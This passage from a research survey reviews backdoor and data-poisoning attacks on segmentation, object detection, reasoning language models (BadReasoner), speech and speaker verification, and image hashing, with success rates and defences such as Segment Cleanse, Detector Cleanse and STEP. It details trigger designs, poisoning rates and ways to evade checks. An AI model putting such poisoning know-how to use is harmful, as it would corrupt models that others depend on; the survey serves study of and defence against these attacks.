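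The K² count assumes that a defender has to try each pair separately. Segment Cleanse, a defence that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, reconstructs triggers for segmentation models. Brosch and Maag ran it on Cityscapes without telling it the target class, so it tried each of the 19 classes as the target. On DeepLabV3+, it cut the success of two versions of the Influencer attack from 89% and 97% to below 1%. Searching by target on ADE20K would take about 150 runs, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

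Segment Cleanse still left ConSeg at 86% on DeepLabV3+ and did little against any of the eight attacks on SegFormer, a transformer model. Cityscapes has few classes, so the number of classes can't explain these failures. ConSeg's trigger is a real object, as was Li's wall, so the wall might have survived this defence better than the line, but none of these papers tested that.

Brosch and Maag's own defence compares the model's final answer with the features deeper inside the network, where a car that the model labels as road often still has the features of a car. It then corrects the pixels where the two disagree, without looking for the trigger, retraining the model or knowing which classes the attacker chose. On Cityscapes, this cut the success rates of all eight attacks to 7.9% or less on DeepLabV3+ and 0.5% or less on SegFormer. It did less well on the PASCAL VOC dataset, where one attack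 still succeeded on 20% of pixels.

Simpler defences give uneven results. Retraining on clean pictures equal to 10% of the training set cut the success rate of the basic Influencer attack from 93% to 8%, but that of the close-trigger version only from 95% to 55%. ConSeg stayed above 80% even with 20% clean data. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector to spot poisoned pictures by their frequency patterns. It recognised Influencer pictures with 87% accuracy but did no better than chance on ConSeg or on Li's scene-object attack. The last result is expected, since Li's attack falsifies labels without altering the pictures.

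### Making objects disappear

A detector returns a list of boxes, so an attacker can also make it leave out an object. Luo and colleagues start from the usual annotation for an object, [*x*, *y*, *w*, *h*, *c*], which gives the centre, width and height of its box, and its class. They put a white patch on the object and change the annotation to [*x*, *y*, 0, 0, *c*]. The box now has no area, and the detector learns to return no box for an object with the patch.

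They argue that people checking the data would overlook this, because annotators often miss objects in crowded pictures. That is plausible if people check by looking at the pictures, but a short script could find every box of zero size. An attacker could evade the script by deleting the entry.

Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, using a patch that covered 1% of each box. They tested three detectors on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, misnames them or draws boxes where there is nothing.

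| Detector | Training | mAP, no trigger | mAP, trigger on every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Benign | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| | Backdoored | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Benign | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| | Backdoored | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | Benign | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| | Backdoored | 41.1 | 13.5 |

The backdoored models lose 26 to 31 points when the patches appear, while the benign models lose only 2 to 4, so covering part of the object explains little of the drop. The table doesn't show how many objects vanished, because mAP mixes missed objects with other errors. Three other patch designs worked about as well as the white one. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on a few objects, including scissors and a phone, and the detector missed them, but the paper gives no scores for this test. Retraining Faster R-CNN on clean data left its mAP on triggered pictures below 15, and pruning made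 it worse.

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, had worked on detectors at about the same time, with four attacks that each depend on a chosen class. In the main experiments that class was "person":

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Creates a false person | 95.4–98.3 |
| Regional misclassification | Turns the object it is on into a person | 59.4–88.2 |
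| Global misclassification | Turns every object in the picture into a person | 47.4–75.7 |
| Object disappearance | Hides a person | 55.3–80.0 |

Object disappearance is the closest to Luo's attack, but it hides only the chosen class, so it depends on having enough examples of that class. When Chan and colleagues poisoned the sheep in their data, which affected just 1% of the pictures, the success rate was 37%. Luo's untargeted attack puts the trigger on randomly chosen objects of any class, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what to hide.

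Chan and colleagues also retrained the backdoored detectors on a different, clean dataset, as someone who downloads a model might do. The object generation attack still worked more than 92% of the time and the disappearance attack 51% to 63% of the time, while both misclassification attacks fell below 19%. They argue that creating a false person only requires the model to retain the trigger, whereas changing an object's class also depends on how the model represents that object, and the two datasets define some classes differently.

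Their defence, Detector Cleanse, mixes features from clean objects into each box and measures how uncertain the detector becomes about the class. Unusually high or low uncertainty suggests a trigger. Detector Cleanse distinguished clean pictures from triggered ones with about 90% accuracy for most of the attacks. Luo and colleagues did not test their attack against it.

### A right answer that takes longer

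*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025, with Li as last author) attacks large reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack is meant to make the reasoning longer, and therefore slower and more expensive to run, while leaving the answer correct. Checking the answers would therefore not reveal the attack.

The attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download, so this is a training-control attack. Some of the fine-tuning examples contain a trigger phrase and reasoning padded with redundant checks, with more padding when the phrase is repeated more times. This lets the attacker set the strength of the backdoor, whereas most backdoors are either on or off.

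Yi and colleagues tested five models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of mixed reasoning tasks, and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on clean data. They measured the length of the reasoning in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At the stronger of the two attack settings, the trigger made the reasoning about three to six times as long. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the backdoored 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote 417 tokens with the trigger and 136 without it, compared with 137 for the model fine-tuned on clean data.

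On the harder mathematics set, MATH-500, the trigger raised that model's accuracy to 76%, compared with 45% for the clean version. The other four models also improved by about 30 points, so the extra reasoning can't all have been redundant. One likely reason for the improvement is that the clean examples had taught the models to reason too briefly. Most of the original chains in the data were under 500 tokens, and the clean versions averaged under 300 on MATH-500.

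The output lengths weaken the case that the attack could overwhelm a service. Even at the stronger setting, no model averaged more than 900 tokens on any of the three datasets, while according to the paper's introduction, reasoning models normally write thousands.

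## How do backdoors work in speech, speaker verification and image search?

People may not notice a small square in the corner of a photograph, but anyone who plays a recording hears all of it. Cai and colleagues therefore built their triggers from pitch and timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. The models they attack match a recording about one second long to one of 10 or 30 commands. These models don't transcribe speech, although the paper's title includes the words "speech recognition".

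### Changing the voice instead of adding a noise

Most earlier attacks added a sound to the recording, such as a burst of noise or a clip of music. People can't hear an ultrasonic trigger, but it shows up in a spectrogram (a picture of how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment), and a simple filter removes it. Ordinary processing may remove it too. The recordings in Cai's dataset have 16,000 samples per second, so they can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz, and ultrasound starts at about 20,000 Hz.

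Cai's pitch attack, pitch boosting and sound masking (PBSM), has two steps. The attacker first raises the pitch of the whole recording by multiplying its frequencies by 2^(n/12), where *n* is the number of semitones. Cai and colleagues used five semitones, which multiplies frequencies by about 1.33 and raises a 200 Hz voice to about 267 Hz. The attacker then finds the loudest tenth of a second and inserts a short, high-pitched tone there. The loud speech makes the tone harder to hear. The tone's position also varies between recordings, which makes it harder to detect with software that looks for a clip shared by many recordings.

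With 10 command words, raising the pitch alone succeeded on 73% to 86% of recordings, depending on the model, and adding the tone increased this to 90% to 96%. A shift of one semitone succeeded only 5% to 38% of the time, but larger shifts distort the voice.

The timbre attack, voiceprint selection and voice conversion (VSVC), uses a particular person's voice as the trigger. The attacker trains a voice conversion model to make any recording sound as if that person had spoken it, then gives the converted recordings the target label. To put several backdoors in one model, the attacker can assign a different voice to each target word, but similar voices with different labels would confuse the model. Cai and colleagues therefore start with the two least similar voices among the candidates and keep adding the one least similar to those already chosen. With three voices, this raised the success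 rate by 4 to 7 points over choosing at random.

Li did not co-write the two 2022 papers that introduced PBSM and VSVC. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites both as the work of Cai and four co-authors.

### How well the speech triggers work

Cai and colleagues poisoned 1% of the Google Speech Commands dataset (about 237 recordings in the 10-word version) and made "left" the target word. They trained four models on each version of the dataset. Ten people listened to five altered recordings from each attack and judged whether they sounded natural.

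| Trigger | Attack success rate (%) | Largest fall in benign accuracy (points) | Rated natural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short noise (PIBA) | 92.1–98.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Background sound (DABA) | 99.2–100.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Ultrasonic pulse | 95.3–99.3 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Guitar-style effects (JingleBack) | 81.1–98.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| PBSM | 90.1–96.6 | 0.7 | 98 |
| VSVC | 92.3–99.6 | 0.9 | 100 |

The new triggers are no more effective than the old ones, but they sounded more natural in a small listening test. The comparison is slightly unfair to JingleBack, because Cai and colleagues used its most effective style and acknowledge that other styles might sound more natural.

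Even when a poisoned recording sounds natural, a listener could notice that its label is wrong, so Cai and colleagues also tried a clean-label version that altered only recordings of the target word. Averaged over the four models, it succeeded 81% of the time with PBSM and 73% with VSVC, but it needed a poisoning rate of 9%. The paper's definition of the rate implies that this means 9% of the whole dataset. If so, the attacker had to alter about 90% of the target word's recordings in a 10-word dataset.

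To test the attacks over the air, they played the triggered recordings through computer speakers and recorded them with a smartphone half a metre away. VSVC still succeeded 80% of the time, but PBSM's success rate fell to 53%. They suggest the phone may not have picked up the high tone well. This is plausible because a ResNet-18 model with the PBSM backdoor responded to only 65% of recordings that had the raised pitch but no tone.

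The defence results are mixed. Retraining ResNet-18 on clean recordings equal to 10% of the training set roughly halved the success rates of both attacks, but they stayed above 45%. Cai and colleagues say the attacks resist this defence "to a large extent", which overstates the result. Pruning reduced the success rate, but it also reduced normal accuracy by about as much.

Yao and colleagues later confirmed that both attacks work on other models, with success rates above 98% on command words, but they argue that software can detect them. They used a speaker verification model to check whether pairs of recordings, one clean and one altered, came from the same person. It matched fewer than 1% of the VSVC pairs, compared with 93.6% of the PBSM pairs. They also say that a pitch-tracking algorithm could expose PBSM, but they did not test one. A defender usually won't have the clean original to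 compare, but could use the same speaker's other recordings if the dataset lists who spoke each clip.

### Getting past a voice check

In speaker verification, the attacker has to pass as someone who may enrol long after training. Zhai and colleagues first adapted BadNets by adding one trigger to recordings from all the speakers in the training set. But training pulls recordings of the same speaker together in feature space and pushes different speakers apart, so recordings with the shared trigger would have to be close to every speaker at once. The model either fails to learn the trigger or moves all the speakers so close together that it can no longer tell them apart.

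They solved this by using a different trigger for each group of similar voices. They averaged each speaker's features from a model trained on clean data, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the speakers into 20 groups. Each group's trigger was a faint tone at its own frequency, and the poisoning rate was 15%. To break in, the attacker plays all 20 triggers in turn and succeeds if the system accepts any of them. The attacker doesn't need to know the customer's voice, as long as it resembles the voices in one of the groups.

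The table shows their results for two models on two datasets. The equal error rate is a system's error rate at the setting where it accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right person, so a lower rate is better for the system's owner.

| Dataset and model | Equal error rate, benign model (%) | Equal error rate, 20 triggers (%) | Attack success, benign model (%) | Attack success, one trigger (%) | Attack success, 20 triggers (%) |
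|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, d-vector | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| TIMIT, x-vector | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.3 |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | 12.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 99.5 | 52.0 |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | 11.3 | 15.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The single trigger worked in only one case, where it raised the equal error rate from 12.0% to 21.1%, which an owner would probably notice. The 20 triggers got into about half the accounts, while a benign model accepted them at most 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues say their attack leaves the equal error rate similar to that of normal training. This is fair for three of the four models, but the x-vector model on VoxCeleb got noticeably worse.

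Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) raise the main practical objection in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*. An attacker may need up to 25 verification attempts, one for each trigger, and they point out that few systems would allow that many. If a system locks an account after three failures and only one of Zhai's 20 tones works on each vulnerable account, the best success rate in the table would fall from 63.5% to about 10%. Using more groups makes the attack more successful but also requires more attempts.

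Fortier and colleagues add that the method failed on large datasets such as VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers. Zhai and colleagues had used only 500 speakers from VoxCeleb. Fortier and colleagues propose an alternative that needs just one attempt. The attacker finds the training speaker whose voice is closest to the victim's and links a clicking sound, like that of a pen or a keyboard, to that speaker. This succeeded up to 90% of the time when the two voices were very similar, but the attacker has to know the victim's voice before poisoning the data.

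Li has since turned the clustering method into a way to protect datasets. *CBW* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the owner of a speech dataset could use it to check whether a company has trained a model on the data without permission. The owner puts the triggers in the dataset before publishing it, and later plays them to the suspect system. Any system sometimes accepts a stranger, so the owner also plays recordings of people who aren't enrolled and tests whether the system accepts the triggers significantly more often. The triggers don't have to work on every account, because the owner needs only a reliable difference over many trials.

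Li and colleagues also tried single-trigger versions using PBSM and VSVC, but these failed in almost all cases. This supports Zhai's explanation that the difficulty comes from making one trigger match everyone, whatever the trigger sounds like.

### Can a detector catch these triggers?

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each recording as it reaches the model, using only the model's answers. The detector changes the recording in two ways. Mixing in someone else's speech usually changes the answer for a normal recording, but a strong trigger can keep the answer the same. Mild changes, such as background noise or a slightly different speed, usually don't affect the answer for a normal recording but can stop a delicate trigger from working. The detector learns how the model's answers for normal recordings vary under 26 such changes and flags any recording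 that doesn't fit the pattern.

STEP detected the speaker verification attack almost perfectly, with an equal error rate of 1.2%. This is the error rate when the detector is set to miss the same share of triggered recordings as it wrongly flags among normal ones. PBSM was harder to detect, with an equal error rate of 8.5%, the highest of the seven attacks in the main test. At that setting, STEP would wrongly flag about 85 of every 1,000 normal recordings.

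The PBSM result comes from a model that identifies speakers, trained with 20% of its data poisoned, so it may not carry over exactly to Cai's command models, which had 1% poisoned. STEP also did well on a command model, averaging an equal error rate of 4.4% across the attacks, but the rate rose to 10–12% on two simpler network designs. Wang and colleagues did not test VSVC. The most similar attack they tried changes the emotional tone of a voice, and STEP detected it with an equal error rate of 6.8%.

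### Steering an image search without a backdoor

Many image search systems save time by turning each picture into a hash code, a short list of pluses and minuses, often 16 to 64 positions long. A neural network trained to give similar pictures similar codes produces these lists. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions where they differ. For example, (+,+,−,+) and (+,−,−,+) have a distance of 1. The system computes the query picture's code and lists the pictures in its database from the smallest distance to the largest.

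In the 2020 paper on adversarial attacks that Li co-wrote, Bai and colleagues alter a query so that the search returns pictures from a class the attacker has chosen. The simplest way is to pick one picture from that class and push the query's code towards its code, but that picture may be untypical. They aim instead for an "anchor code", which they find by a majority vote at each position. Suppose three pictures of cats have these codes:

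- (+,+,−,+)
- (+,−,−,+)
- (+,+,+,−)

The first position has three pluses, the second has two pluses, the third has two minuses and the fourth has two pluses, so the anchor code is (+,+,−,+). Its distances from the three codes are 0, 1 and 2, a total of 3. If an attacker used the third picture's code instead, the total would be 5. The majority vote always gives the smallest possible total, because each position adds one for every code that differs from the anchor there.

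The attacker then makes small changes to the query's pixels until its code is close to the anchor code. A measure called t-MAP scores the search rankings as if the attacker's chosen class were the right answer. On ImageNet with 48-position codes, t-MAP was 1.64% for unaltered queries, 62.50% when the attacker aimed for a single random picture and 82.31% with the anchor code. This last score is higher than the 67.80% the same system scored at finding the right class for normal queries.

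### A backdoor in the search model

*Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor attack called CIBA. Li is not an author, but four of the paper's five authors had worked on the 2020 paper with Li. CIBA's trigger is a small patch in the corner of the picture. The attack reuses the anchor code to design this patch, so that any picture with it gets a code close to the anchor code of the target class.

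CIBA is a clean-label attack, so the attacker puts the patch only on training pictures of the target class, such as yurts. With classifiers, attackers also distort those pictures to make the model rely on the patch. This works less well on hashing, because the codes can all change in the same way. In the extreme case, the distortion flips every position, so (+,+,−,+) and (+,−,−,+) become (−,−,+,−) and (−,+,+,−). Each code is now as far as possible from its original, but the two still differ from each other in only one position, so the model can still learn the yurts as a compact group without using the patch.

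Gao and colleagues therefore add a second aim of pushing the codes of the distorted pictures away from one another. This makes the patch the best clue that the pictures belong together. The team altered 60 of about 10,000 training pictures. The table gives t-MAP with 48-position codes, averaged over five target classes for each dataset.

| What the attacker adds to the 60 pictures | ImageNet | Places365 | MS-COCO |
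|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (benign model) | 19.2 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| Patch only | 54.8 | 47.6 | 34.3 |
| Patch and random noise | 48.9 | 42.0 | 27.2 |
| Patch and ordinary adversarial distortion | 68.8 | 82.7 | 58.3 |
| Patch and CIBA's distortion | 74.7 | 90.9 | 63.5 |

Performance on normal ImageNet queries stayed at about 68%. The benign model's 19.2 is high compared with the 1.64 that Bai and colleagues measured for unaltered queries, probably because the patch can fool a normally trained model to some extent. If so, part of the 74.7 comes from an adversarial effect that needs no backdoor.

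CIBA's added techniques matter mainly when the attacker can't change labels. Plain BadNets works very well on image search if the attacker can use false labels and nobody checks them. With 5% of the data poisoned this way, it reached a t-MAP of 99.8% for the yurt class. Its clean-label version, with 0.6% poisoned, reached only 1.3% on the same class, compared with 66.8% for CIBA.

CIBA also works best when the attacker knows the design of the victim's network. When Gao and colleagues prepared the attack on one network and used it on three others, t-MAP ranged from 36% to 62%, even with a larger patch and 90 altered pictures. Among the defences they tried, adding a moderate amount of random noise during training brought t-MAP below 40% with little harm to normal searches, but removing the backdoor completely took enough noise to make those searches poor. Another method, which tries to make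 the model unlearn suspicious training examples, cut t-MAP to 22.7% but also cut normal performance from about 68% to 41.9%.

*Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack on image search that needs no trigger. The first author is Shuai Li, not Yiming Li. The attacker poisons the training data so that one particular, unaltered picture brings up results from a class the attacker has chosen. To do this, the attacker makes small changes to pictures of that class, so that training on them shifts the model in nearly the same direction as training on the chosen picture with a false label would.

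The researchers altered 65 pictures, or 0.05% of the training set, in a 100-class version of ImageNet. They counted the attack as successful if more than 30% of the top 40 results came from the target class. It succeeded for 78.2% of the chosen queries with one hashing method and 82.6% with another. BadNets succeeded less than 1% of the time at that poisoning rate, but reached 88.0% and 97.6% when the rate was ten times higher. Unlike a BadNets trigger, which works on any picture, this attack works only on pictures chosen in advance. It also depends on knowing something about the victim's network, and it succeeded only 16% to 36% of the time on two designs that the attackers had not prepared for.
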